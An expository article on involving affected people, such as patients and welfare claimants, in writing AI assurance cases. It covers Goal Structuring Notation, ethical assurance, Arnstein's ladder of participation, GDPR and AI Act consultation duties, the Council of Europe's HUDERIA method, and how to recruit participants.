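# Involving affected people in writing AI assurance cases

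## Assurance cases and the proposal to write them with affected people

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The property is most often safety, and a case whose top claim is that a system is acceptably safe is called a safety case. Engineers have written safety cases for decades for aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and medical devices, largely to satisfy regulators. More recently, researchers have adapted the method to artificial intelligence (AI), and some want it to cover fairness, explainability and accountability as well. They also want people outside the development team to help write and challenge the argument, especially those whose lives the system changes, such as patients ranked by a hospital tool or families scored by a child-welfare tool.

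Few published AI assurance cases were written with the help of affected people. Most of the evidence on whether the idea works comes from related work, such as participatory AI projects, studies of public-sector algorithms and older safety engineering.

### The parts of an assurance case

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as an argument that a system will work as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. An argument that a tool is fair in one hospital's emergency department therefore does not carry over to a psychiatric ward.

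Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, work through an invented example, a machine-learning tool that sorts incoming hospital patients by their expected risk of getting worse. Cut down to five statements, and with an assumption added for illustration, the argument could run like this:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Top goal | When healthcare professionals use the tool in a formal healthcare setting, it helps advance health equity. |
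| Claim | The model produces fair outputs, because its developers trained it under a particular fairness constraint. |
| Evidence | Test results show how the trained model performs for each group of patients. |
| Warrant | The constraint suits this setting, because a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose it after deliberation. |
| Assumption | The patients who come to the hospital resemble those in the test data. |

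The top goal is the broadest claim in the case. Context specifies which hospital, tool and definition of health equity the goal refers to. An assumption is a statement that the authors rely on without supporting it.

A warrant is the reason a piece of evidence supports a claim, an idea that Burr and Leslie take from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. If you hear a knock and conclude that your friend is at the door, the knock supports that conclusion only because you expect your friend at this hour. In the hospital example, the test results can't show that the developers picked the right notion of fairness. The warrant is that a representative group of affected people helped to choose it. If the group was unrepresentative, or merely approved a choice that the developers had already made, the argument fails even though every test result is correct.

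### Goal Structuring Notation and the six steps

Until the 1990s, industrial safety cases consisted almost entirely of prose, and readers struggled to find the argument in it. Researchers at the University of York first tried to apply Toulmin's scheme directly. Their industrial partners, including Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace, needed to show their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the researchers combined Toulmin's ideas with the goal hierarchies that software engineers were using to specify requirements. The result was Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing the argument as a diagram. Rectangles hold claims, circles refer to evidence, parallelograms describe the reasoning between one level of claims and the next, and arrows connect the shapes.

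The notation spread through defence, air traffic control, rail and medical devices. According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, the software firm Adelard reported that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. York wrote that account to demonstrate the impact of its own research, and it is better evidence that the notation was adopted than that it prevented accidents. In its guidance, *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts other ways of setting out the argument, but it wants new projects to draw the diagram early, while they can still plan which evidence to collect.

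Tim Kelly, then a doctoral student at York, published a six-step method for building such arguments in 1998. The Safety-Critical Systems Club illustrates the steps with a factory press.

1. Identify the goal: the press is acceptably safe to operate in a particular plant.
2. Define the basis for the goal, by pointing to documents that describe the press, its operation and the plant.
3. Identify a strategy for supporting the goal. The example uses two: deal with every identified operating hazard, and comply with every applicable safety standard.
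4. Define the basis for the strategy, which here means attaching the list of hazards and the list of standards.
5. Elaborate the strategy into narrower claims, for instance that the press adequately controls the risk of its drive machinery trapping an operator's hands. Repeat the earlier steps for each new claim until it is simple enough to support directly.
6. Identify the evidence, such as an inspection report on the safety cage around the drive belts.

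If the list of hazards in the fourth step leaves one out, the press can still injure someone even if the rest of the argument is flawless. The person who works the press every day may well know of a hazard that its designers missed. Yet the Safety-Critical Systems Club gives developers, engineers, independent assessors and certification authorities as examples of the key stakeholders who should understand and debate a case, and does not mention the operator.

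A well-presented argument can also be false. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, and the official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and become a paperwork exercise. The review criticised how the work was done, not the notation, and called GSN a useful way to present a complex safety argument. Burr and Leslie concede that nobody has shown conclusively how far assurance cases improve outcomes. They cite two reasons from the safety literature. The disasters that safety cases are meant to prevent are too rare for useful statistics, and industries build their cases so differently that researchers cannot easily tell which features matter. Even if participation improves an assurance case, it is therefore uncertain how much that improves outcomes.

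### Burr and Leslie's extension to ethical goals

Burr and Leslie (2022), *Ethical assurance*, extends assurance cases beyond safety. A power station can run safely and reliably and still pollute its surroundings, so a conventional safety case may leave out the harm its neighbours mind most. Burr and Leslie, both at the Alan Turing Institute in London, kept the structure of the assurance case but allowed its top-level goal to be fairness, explainability, sustainability or another ethical aim. They call this ethical assurance. Their manuscript dates from October 2021, and the journal *AI and Ethics* published the final version online in June 2022.

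They describe the work as a cycle of reflection, action and justification. A project team first asks which goals matter and what must be true of the system, and of how the team runs the project, to meet them. It then acts, by assessing likely impacts or checking the training data, and keeps records, which it uses to build the argument. The team repeats this cycle during design, development and deployment, because early reflection can still change the product. In the hospital example, the team might notice at the planning stage that its data contain nothing about poor working conditions, which are common among local patients. It could then collect better data or conclude that it should not build the tool.

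Burr and Leslie's case for participation begins with the point that a principle such as fairness cannot guide developers until somebody specifies what it requires in a particular setting. People who all endorse fairness may want different things from it, and evidence alone cannot settle which specification is right. They argue that a specification's authority comes from the deliberation behind it, which must meet standards such as following a fair democratic process, and a development team that decides alone does not meet those standards. Burr and Leslie therefore consider participation necessary for "moral legitimacy as well as social license", and they also expect it to help answer the charge of ethics-washing.

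Burr and Leslie join moral legitimacy and social licence in one phrase, but a system can have one without the other. Moral legitimacy concerns whether the people responsible reached a judgement in a way that others have reason to accept. Social licence is the public's actual acceptance, and they attribute the failure of several contact-tracing systems, and the waste of public money on them, to its absence. The public may accept a tool that nobody has explained to it, or reject a system that came out of careful deliberation.

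Burr and Leslie also draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who held that trust is feasible only where people can actively check one another's claims. They infer that a team should treat its case as open to revision when someone objects to a claim or to the goal itself. Like O'Neill, they grant that many people find such checking hard.

This argument is philosophical, its example is invented, and "necessary" is a strong word. A sceptic could object that parliaments, regulators and courts already decide what counts as fair on the public's behalf. That objection is strong where the law is specific, but much weaker where the law leaves a developer to choose among several statistical definitions of fairness that favour different patients. An ethical assurance case has to defend those choices.

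The proposal has been partly put into practice. The Alan Turing Institute and the University of York have built free software for writing assurance cases, where users can publish an argument, comment on other people's and borrow reusable templates called argument patterns. In their description of the software, *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, they say they want a wider range of people to help create ethical standards, and they admit that wide involvement may take considerable time and staff. *Fair by design* (2024) says the cases are meant to help affected stakeholders understand and evaluate claims about a system, but expects the software to interest mainly developers. That treats stakeholders as readers of the cases, whereas Burr and Leslie had hoped they would help write them. In a related project, *Ethics in conversation* (2023), researchers held four workshops to build an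 ethics argument for Dora, an AI voice agent used in healthcare. The paper's own multidisciplinary authors applied the argument.

### Affected people, other stakeholders and expert reviewers

Writers on assurance often use the term "affected stakeholders", which blurs the difference between stakeholders and affected people. Stakeholders are everyone with an interest in a system, including the company that sells it, the hospital that buys it and the regulator that oversees it. Affected people are those whose lives, rights or work the system changes, whether or not they use it or pay for it. They include a nurse who must act on a triage tool's scores and a patient who never learns that the tool exists.

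The difference has practical consequences, as Pandey and Saxena (2026) found in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* when they examined public records on three government systems. One was the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls a county hotline in Pennsylvania. The county described community engagement as a priority and counted six project meetings, three of them held early on to gather feedback from "key external stakeholders". According to a process evaluation, these were county staff, caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no record of families taking part in any of the 22 documents they studied, eight of which concerned Allegheny. The documents don't prove that no parent took part, but nobody could use them as evidence that families helped to shape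 the tool.

Allegheny had an outside ethics review, and the two reviewers judged the tool ethically appropriate. Pandey and Saxena object that the reviewers treated the matter as one of predictive accuracy and never asked whether signs of poverty should count as signs of danger to a child. Parents under investigation might have raised that question.

Expert third-party review and participation serve different purposes. A reviewer contributes technical skill and some independence from the developer, and can establish whether a test was sound or whether a document supports the claim based on it. Most parents cannot check an error rate, and it would be unreasonable to make the case depend on their doing so. They can contribute their experience of the system's effects and have a say in what the system is for, which no reviewer can do on their behalf. Burr and Leslie's hospital example includes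 both kinds of involvement. The team asks clinical experts and social care workers to check the training data for bias, which is expert review, and relies on a representative group, including stakeholders, to choose the fairness constraint.

### Three hopes, and the evidence each would need

Advocates of participation hope it will bring better knowledge of harms, a more transparent argument and fairer decisions. A single workshop can achieve one of these without the others, so evidence of one should not count as evidence of the rest.

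One argument for involving affected people is that it improves knowledge of the system, since no single party sees all of it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness and safety called the Columbia Convening, argues that technical documents may miss what communities know from experience, including failures that arise only in real use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this idea to a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Their eight participants were four municipal employees, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. The researchers drew a map of the system, largely from the city's public register of algorithms. Most participants marked it up, and the researchers used their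 additions in a safety analysis. One ombudsman employee said the tool's checks might run on out-of-date personal data. From this, the researchers traced a path to harm in which a caseworker trusts the tool, misses the error and wrongly refuses someone benefits.

de Troya and colleagues conclude that the contributions exposed hazards that the register alone would have hidden. That is a modest baseline, since a register entry is a short public notice and not a competent internal safety analysis. Some of the additions came from the city's own staff, no benefit claimant took part, and the hazards were possible ones rather than recorded injuries. A stronger test would compare the hazards that experts list alone with those they list alongside affected people, and then see which ones occur.

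Transparency is a separate matter, because participants may learn a great deal that never reaches anyone else. The Dutch city's register disclosed only that officials had carried out a fundamental-rights assessment. The researchers could read the assessment because municipal staff cooperated. Where it should have given error metrics, they found a remark that errors were too marginal to quantify, a gap that a citizen could not have discovered from the register.

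The support for the second hope is mostly recommendations. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) counts 16 organisations whose guidance encourages stakeholder involvement as a route to public understanding and trust. In *Argument-based assurance cases*, the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, suggests a plain-language summary for the person who receives a decision and a fuller version for experts and auditors. Neither source shows that people understand more as a result. Researchers could test this by watching outsiders try to trace a claim to its support and find what is missing. Surveys of trust would not be enough, because people can trust an argument they cannot follow.

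"Fairer decisions" can mean that the people affected had a fair say, or that the results treat them more fairly. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* appeals to the first sense, on the democratic principle that people affected by a system should have a voice in its oversight. *The Right to AI* (2025) reports an example of the second, a participatory project that redirected donations towards organisations serving poorer communities with limited access to food, but it treats as contested whether participation generally changes decisions or stays symbolic. Showing that participation made decisions fairer in either sense requires knowing what the developer would have decided without it and who gained from the change. A long list of newly found hazards does not show this, because a developer can learn of a harm from residents, describe it candidly in the assurance case and still deploy the system.

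### Arnstein's ladder and token consultation

Whether people's views can alter a decision depends on how much power they have, and the usual vocabulary for describing that power comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) drew on her experience of federal urban renewal, anti-poverty and Model Cities programmes to rank participation on eight rungs, according to how much power citizens had over the result. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win support or to correct the participants, which Arnstein does not count as participation. She calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, degrees of tokenism, because citizens may hear, speak or advise while officials keep the right to decide. Citizens begin to have power at the sixth rung, partnership, where they can negotiate, and they have more under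 delegated power and citizen control. Arnstein meant the ladder to be provocative, and she acknowledged that it treats the powerful and the powerless as single blocs when neither is, and that real programmes might need 150 rungs.

In assurance cases, token consultation means asking for views with no real chance that they will change a decision. Arnstein thought that inviting opinions could be a legitimate step, but that it was a sham when officials offered nothing else, because it gave no assurance that anyone would heed the answers. *Reality Check* (2025), on the evaluation of AI, similarly distinguishes traditional consultation from co-creation, in which people from outside the developer work with designers from first defining the setting through to monitoring.

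Two of Arnstein's cases show that the form of a participation exercise does not determine whether residents influence the decision. At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked a largely hostile crowd to vote by show of hands on the parts of a funding proposal that residents had not helped to draft, asking, for example, who was in favour of a health clinic. In Denver, planners had assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to drop the education programme and set up credit institutions in the neighbourhood instead.

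## What the rules require and what participants may decide

Before inviting anyone, the organiser of a participation exercise has to decide what the participants may change and who makes the final decision on each point. The Denver residents could change the purpose of the programme. If the planners had asked them only when to hold the consumer classes, they would have achieved very little, even with the same knowledge.

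### Six decisions in an assurance case

An assurance case depends on at least six decisions that affected people might want to influence. For Burr and Leslie's hypothetical hospital tool, an organiser could divide them as follows.

| Decision | Question for the hospital | Possible last word |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | Should software rank patients at all, or would more nurses help them more? | The hospital's board, with a patient group able to refuse |
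| Purpose | Should the tool find patients who need urgent care, or patients who can safely go home? | The hospital and patients jointly |
| Acceptable risk | How many patients who are getting worse may the tool miss? | The hospital, within safety law and after hearing from patients |
| Fairness measure | Should errors be equally common in every group, or should a score mean the same risk in every group? | Patients and staff jointly, among the lawful options |
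| Evidence | Which harms need testing, and did the tests measure them properly? | Patients on which harms to test, specialists on whether the tests are sound |
| Wording | Can a patient follow the claim, and is it accurate? | Patients on clarity, the authors on accuracy |

The order of the decisions matters because early ones narrow later ones. A patient who may comment only on the wording cannot usefully object that the ward needs nurses. Participants' power also has limits in every row. They cannot vote to change a failed test to a pass, and their agreement does not make unlawful discrimination lawful.

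The case for sharing power is strongest in the choice of fairness measure. When groups fall ill at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy both measures in the table. A statistician can explain which patients each measure would disadvantage and how, but choosing between the measures is a value judgement, and the patients will bear the consequences.

### Advice, shared decisions and vetoes

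The arguments about how much power to give participants come from law and ethics, not from experiments on assurance cases. In the simplest arrangement, participants advise and the developer or the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital) decides. The main argument for this is that these organisations remain legally responsible, so they can reasonably expect to keep the decision. If the tool injures a patient, the patient will sue the hospital or the manufacturer, and a patient panel's approval will not release either from liability. An advisory role also suits small groups, because eight volunteers have no mandate from other patients. However, as Arnstein pointed out, nothing obliges the organisation to act on their advice.

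Sometimes the argument in an assurance case holds only if participants share in a decision rather than just advise on it. In the hospital example, the warrant for the fairness constraint is that a representative group chose it. If the hospital took the group's advice and then picked a different constraint, that warrant would be false, and the developers would need another reason why their constraint suits the setting. But shared decisions need a rule for deadlock, and participants without technical advisers may end up endorsing whatever the developer's experts recommend.

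Participants with a veto can stop the system, or a particular use of it, but do not design it. Using a veto takes less technical knowledge than designing, and the possibility of a veto gives the developer a reason to negotiate early. A veto can also be reconciled with legal responsibility. A hospital can promise not to switch the tool on without the panel's consent and remain fully responsible for its decision to switch it on. It could not reasonably accept a panel with the power to force deployment, because it would then be responsible for a decision it had opposed. Public authorities have less freedom to grant a veto, since the law may forbid them to hand a statutory decision to anyone else.

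The serious objection to a veto is that a panel could protect its own members by blocking a tool that would have helped other people. Refusing the tool leaves the existing way of ranking patients in place, which may be worse. A narrow veto reduces this problem. It would cover one named decision, such as using the tool in a psychiatric ward, and would belong to the people whom that decision exposes to the most harm. The invitation should state which arrangement the organiser has chosen, because people who think they are voting and later learn that they were advising have good reason not to come back.

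### The legal minimum in December 2026

The law leaves most of these choices to the organiser. One duty to consult comes from data protection law. Before an organisation uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk, it must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks and safeguards. Article 35(9) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in *Chapter IV Controller and processor*, requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to "seek the views of data subjects or their representatives", but only "where appropriate" and "without prejudice to the protection of commercial or public interests" or to security. UK law has the same wording, in *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*.

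The word "shall" in Article 35(9) makes consultation compulsory when it is appropriate, but the controller first decides whether it is. A company might decide not to consult because asking would reveal its commercial plans. The duty also covers only data subjects, the people whose data the organisation uses, so it leaves out some affected people. For example, a lender that scores a man's records also affects the family who would have lived in the house he wanted to buy.

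The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives the views of data subjects their own heading, just before the conclusion and decision, in the explainer for its assessment template (EDPB, 2026). This makes omissions easier for an inspector to spot and question.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate fundamental rights impact assessment for some high-risk systems. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or certain kinds of insurance. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, what specific harms they risk, and how humans will oversee it. The deployer must also set out what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain, and notify a national regulator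 of the results.

The article does not require the deployer to ask any member of those groups. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an assessment the system's provider has already carried out. A hospital could therefore adopt a list of harms from a vendor that had never spoken to the hospital's patients.

The EU AI Act addresses consultation in *Recital 96*, which suggests that, where appropriate, deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of groups likely to be affected, independent experts and civil society organisations. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but create no duties of their own. "Could" is also weaker than the GDPR's "shall". However, the recital describes a larger role for stakeholders than the GDPR does, since they could help conduct the assessment and design the response to harms, as well as give their views.

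Even Article 27 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed it to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same date for the rules on this class of systems. Systems already on the market or in service by that date are exempt unless their design is significantly changed. However, deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

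The amended article also lets a deployer reuse parts of its data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment, and it requires the EU's AI Office to write a template questionnaire so that deployers can comply "in a simplified manner". A hospital that asked patients for their views in the data protection assessment can reuse their answers. Article 27 does not require consultation, so a hospital that judged it inappropriate for the data protection assessment can complete both assessments without asking patients.

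Campaigners had criticised the article before the delay. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) calls for active participation in the assessments and objects to the article's limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards". ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, welcomed the new assessments. It argued that its members were particularly well placed to advise on them, but such advice would be expert review rather than participation by affected people.

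In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, lists consulting end users and the public among the minimum practices for federal agencies that use high-impact AI. It replaced a 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, which required agencies to consult affected communities about AI that bears on people's rights. An end user may be the agency's own caseworker, so the new wording could matter to the families whom caseworkers investigate. Both memoranda apply to agencies, not private developers.

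None of these European, British or American provisions requires anyone to write an assurance case with affected people, so an AI developer that shares decisions with them is going beyond these rules and has to write the terms itself. Australian law, by contrast, requires offshore oil and gas operators to involve their workers in preparing a safety case.

### HUDERIA's zero questions and engagement steps

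The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, offers more detailed guidance. HUDERIA is its method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines a methodology that the organisation's Committee of Ministers approved in February 2025 with resources for risk analysis that the committee approved a year later. Neither part is binding, and states that join the Council of Europe's convention on AI may use all of HUDERIA, some of it or another method, provided they meet their duties under the convention.

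HUDERIA has four elements. A project team analyses the system's context and risks, engages stakeholders, assesses the impacts in detail and plans how to reduce them. In the context analysis, the team identifies who might be affected and grades each possible harm by its seriousness, its reach, how far anyone could reverse it and how probable it is. The team also considers a set of "zero questions" about whether the benefits of building or deploying the system outweigh the risks:

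- Would existing technology or procedures solve the problem better?
- Will the system meet the deployer's needs?
- Will its effects be equitable across the affected groups?
- Are the data good and representative enough?
- Are there enough staff and money to control the risks?
- How might people misuse it, or use it beyond its intended purpose?

Parents in Allegheny might have wanted to answer these questions. But in HUDERIA's usual order, the questions come before stakeholder engagement, and the team may do its initial scoping from project documents and desk research. The team may therefore have already decided to build before it involves affected people. The guidance allows teams to change the order, and a team that wants affected people to influence whether to build should move engagement earlier.

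The engagement process has five steps.

1. **Stakeholder analysis.** The team identifies the groups that the system may affect, or that may affect it, and compares their interests, rights and vulnerabilities. The guidance draws attention to people who face disproportionate risk, are especially vulnerable to harm or have little influence over the design.
2. **Positionality reflection.** Team members consider how their own background, education and institution limit what they notice, and whose viewpoint is missing.
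3. **Objectives.** The team sets out how and why it is engaging people.
4. **Method.** The team chooses a form of engagement that fits the participants' needs, taking account of time, money, digital access and the difficulty of reaching isolated groups.
5. **Implementation.** The team carries out the engagement and documents it.

The criteria for choosing a method include training for participants at risk of marginalisation and a named person or unit responsible for following up on mitigation measures. The steps do not include telling participants which decisions remain open or who will make them. A team could add this step when it sets its objectives. The Council of Europe planned to adopt fuller engagement resources during 2026, including detailed questions and examples of methods.

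A team may skip the engagement process entirely. The chapter on engagement opens with "A decision on whether to run this step can be considered", and a footnote leaves the final choice of process to "the discretion of the authorities or, where applicable, the AI project teams". Affected people contribute to the mitigation plan only "if and as appropriate".

### What the Turing Institute and civil society groups had proposed

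The Alan Turing Institute wrote the original proposal for HUDERIA and submitted it to the Council of Europe in September 2021. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into four linked processes, the last of which is an assurance case.

| | Leslie and colleagues | Council of Europe, 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Intended status | A tool for complying with a binding legal framework | Non-binding guidance |
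| Amount of engagement | In proportion to the risk | In proportion to the risk, and the team may decide against it |
| Last engagement step | Rights-holders help to revisit the team's work and report on it | The team carries out and documents the engagement |
| Mitigation plan | The team and stakeholders design it together | Affected people contribute "if and as appropriate" |
| Assurance case | The fourth element | Not among the four elements |

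The team would have built the assurance case by following much the same cycle as in Burr and Leslie's ethical assurance. The finished argument was meant to give stakeholders "demonstrable assurance" that the evidence supported the team's claims.

In this outline, the project team builds the argument and the stakeholders are its audience. Affected people would have helped judge how severe the harms were and design the remedies, and then read the case. Dropping the assurance case therefore meant that they lost more as readers than as authors, because they could no longer use it to check whether the remedies they had helped design were in place and working. The 2026 text retains a periodic review of the system and a call for teams to communicate their findings publicly, but it does not require them to set out an argument linking the evidence to their claims.

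Civil society groups had wanted to go further than the Turing Institute. In *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights*, Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked the Council of Europe to give vulnerable and marginalised groups "meaningful decision-making power", such as veto and voting rights. They wanted affected communities to have a say in whether and when to deploy a system, and civil society representatives to receive money and training. Under their proposal, developers and deployers would submit their assessments to a public-led body that could approve the product or ask for changes, and anyone could read the results in public registers.

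Their reasoning draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as having to explain oneself to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. A team that evaluates its own impact assessment has no such forum. The two organisations warned that such an assessment could do more harm than good by making a dangerous system look approved. They also reported that 81 per cent of respondents to a Council of Europe consultation favoured impact assessments for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, although that shows support for assessments in general and not for a veto.

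The 2026 text includes some of what they asked for, such as capacity building and attention to marginalised groups. Its engagement chapter doesn't give participants votes or a veto, and because the text is guidance without legal force, it cannot require a developer to submit to an outside body.

### Whether engagement should be optional

There is a reasonable case for leaving engagement to discretion. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, a short summary of the method, presents flexibility as a way to suit different contexts, needs and capacities without overburdening the makers of low-risk systems. A town does not need the same process for software that schedules road repairs as for software that scores benefit claimants. The method also has to work alongside the laws of many states, and developers can ignore non-binding guidance that is too demanding. Compulsory engagement might also produce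 more meetings like the one in New Haven, where officials satisfied the requirement but residents changed little.

A team has to judge a system's risk before it can decide how much engagement is needed. Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked how anyone could know a system's human rights risks before assessing them. A team that overlooks a harm will rate the system as low-risk, conclude that it need not consult anyone, and never meet the people who could have corrected it. HUDERIA's main safeguard against such oversights, the positionality reflection, is part of the engagement process, so a team that skips engagement also skips the reflection. A team that wants to launch the system also has a motive to find engagement unnecessary.

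It is therefore much easier to defend letting teams choose how to engage people than letting them choose whether to do so. A team knows better than a rule-maker whether to hold interviews or a public meeting. But once its own analysis has found that a system could seriously harm people, the team should have to consult some of them. Someone outside the team should approve any exception and publish the reasons. HUDERIA would allow this because it leaves the choice to authorities as well as project teams, and a government could make such a rule for its own agencies.

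## Choosing who takes part and when

A team that has to consult affected people must first find out who they are, and it can't rely on its existing contacts for this. For example, a hospital planning a triage tool already talks to doctors, managers and the software supplier, but the patients with the most to lose may have no contact with the project. The team must then choose a few participants from a large group and decide when to involve them.

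### Finding affected people

ECNL and SocietyInside's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) gives organisers six tests for finding people to involve, adapted from a tool by the Consultation Institute. ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, is one of the two groups that wanted HUDERIA to include votes and vetoes. Three of the tests identify people whom a system affects directly, indirectly or only in particular circumstances. The other three identify people whose help the project needs, people with expertise and people with relevant experience. An organiser who looked only for help and expertise could invite many stakeholders but nobody the system might harm.

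For the hospital tool, the search could go like this:

1. List the people who use the system. These are the nurses who see the scores and the doctors who act on them.
2. List the people it judges, meaning every patient who gets a score, whether or not they know about it. Read through the model's inputs as well, because one that looks neutral can single out a group. ECNL and SocietyInside give the example of passenger screening that uses the distance from a traveller's home to the airport, which may indirectly reveal ethnic or economic background.
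3. Take each kind of error and ask who bears it. If the tool misses a patient who is getting worse, that patient suffers, and perhaps also the relative who provides care afterwards. If it raises a false alarm, the nurses attend to one patient while others wait, so the harm falls on people whom the tool may have scored correctly.
4. Mark those with the least power to complain, such as unconscious patients, small children, people who share no language with the staff, and migrants who fear giving their names.
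5. Look for whoever is missing. Compare the list with records of admissions, interpreter bookings and patients who left before a doctor saw them. Then show it to interpreters, porters and local charities, and ask each of them who else belongs on it.

HUDERIA's stakeholder analysis covers similar ground, but a project team can complete it without consulting anyone outside the team. ECNL and SocietyInside also suggest starting with an internal brainstorm, although they quote the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock's warning that designers tend to imagine users like themselves. Asking outsiders in the fifth step helps counter that tendency.

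ECNL tried the framework with the social media platform Discord in 2023 and 2024, on models that detect abuse and harassment. It concluded that AI companies without ties to civil society find it hard to identify stakeholders and should work with a trusted organisation. ECNL filled that role in the pilot, so it was recommending its own kind of service. But the difficulty is real, since a hospital's complaints office, for example, knows only the patients who complained.

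To decide whom to approach first, ECNL and SocietyInside recommend placing each group on a grid according to how much the system affects it and how much influence it has. People whom the system affects heavily but who have little influence, such as migrants whom border officials assess for risk, should come before investors and think tanks. The grid works only if the team redraws it for each system. In the framework's example, elderly people with little knowledge of AI appear under low impact and low influence, but an 80-year-old in an emergency department depends heavily on the triage tool.

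ECNL and SocietyInside recommend also involving the general public when a technology may affect a large share of citizens, change the direction of policy in an area such as policing or healthcare, or challenge fundamental rights while possibly serving the public interest. For example, a triage tool for one hospital probably needs input from that hospital's patients and neighbours, but a national rule on how every hospital should rank patients needs a wider debate.

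### Ways to choose participants

Suppose the tool will score 40,000 patients a year and the hospital can work closely with twelve of them. The hospital has four main ways to choose the twelve. The comparison below is based on reasoning about which patients each method reaches, not on trials with assurance cases.

| Method | Likely bias | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Elected representatives, such as a patient council or union delegates | Favours people who vote and stand for office, and can overlook minorities among the voters | Low if a suitable body exists, high if the hospital must create one |
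| Community organisations | Favours people whom an organisation already serves, and the organisation's own priorities | Staff time at the organisation, and time to build trust |
| Random selection | Misses people absent from the list, people who decline and most small groups | Many invitations, plus support for people with no experience of such work |
| Open call | Favours people with free time, confidence and strong opinions | Cheap to advertise, but slow to correct if the wrong mix applies |

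Random selection works badly for small panels, even though it seems the fairest method. If one patient in fifty is deaf, a panel of twelve drawn at random has about a 78 per cent chance of including no deaf patient. The hospital can reserve places for the groups most exposed to harm, but the panel then no longer represents the patients as a whole, so its majority vote is a poor estimate of what most patients want.

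Community organisations are better at reaching people whom a random draw misses. Some can also speak for people who cannot attend. ECNL and SocietyInside accept "proxies" such as charities, researchers, relatives and carers, who can describe a group's experience without belonging to it. A proxy may be the only option for an unconscious patient. But carers have their own interests, and an exhausted carer may want the patient admitted to hospital when the patient would rather go home. The assurance case should therefore record the contribution as the carer's, not the patient's.

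Even within one group, people disagree. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil society, warns in its *Guidance for Inclusive AI* that members of a community differ, however carefully an organiser selects them. Because user research usually focuses on the average user, it recommends seeking out people far from the average. The hospital might invite two or three people from each of the most exposed groups, so that no one person has to represent all deaf patients or all refugees.

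The right method depends on which part of the argument the participants will support. To find unknown hazards, the hospital needs people with unusual and varied experience. It can find them through community organisations, and the group need not be representative. An elected body or a group drawn at random with reserved places could support the warrant that a representative group chose the fairness constraint, but twelve volunteers who answered a poster could not. If participants will hold a veto, the people they represent should have some way to replace them.

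Organisers also need to record how they recruited. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) examined recruitment in 37 participatory AI projects and interviewed five researchers. It reports that finding and engaging all the relevant groups remains difficult in practice, and recommends recruiting through relationships and documenting the process more reflectively. In an assurance case, this record is part of the evidence, because readers can judge whether participants were "representative" only if they know whom the hospital invited, through which channels, and who declined. The channel alone can change who takes part. When Amsterdam used ECNL and SocietyInside's framework for its "scan bikes", which use image recognition in public spaces, the city learned that its usual channels did not suit everyone and that some residents preferred WhatsApp or email.

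### How assurance methods leave people out

An organiser may follow a published assurance method and still miss affected people, because the method's list of roles has no place for them. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, proposed a method and software platform for ethics assurance cases that starts from "user requirements". They identify seven groups of stakeholders:

- AI suppliers, who create and support the system
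- the suppliers' administrators
- AI regulators
- administrators of the assurance platform
- ethics validators, who check the supplier's evidence
- AI users, who rely on the system to inform their decisions
- visitors and the general public

Members of the public may read the assurance case to understand the system and assess any remaining risks. However, Zhou and Chen leave them and both groups of administrators out of the next step, which models the other groups' goals and how those groups depend on one another. The team then uses those goals to work out which ethical losses would be unacceptable, what could lead to them and what the system must do to prevent them. If a loss matters only to people outside the model, the team may never write a requirement about it.

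Zhou and Chen apply the method to an AI system that shortlists job applicants, but none of the seven groups is for applicants, and the "users" are the recruiters. An applicant could read the finished case as a member of the public, whereas validators and regulators question the supplier until the answers satisfy them. The example requirements do cover some of applicants' interests, including freedom from gender bias and transparent shortlisting. But applicants might have asked for something else, such as fair treatment of a gap in employment or a way to correct a misread CV. A simple fix would be to add applicants as an eighth group at the start and include their goals in the model.

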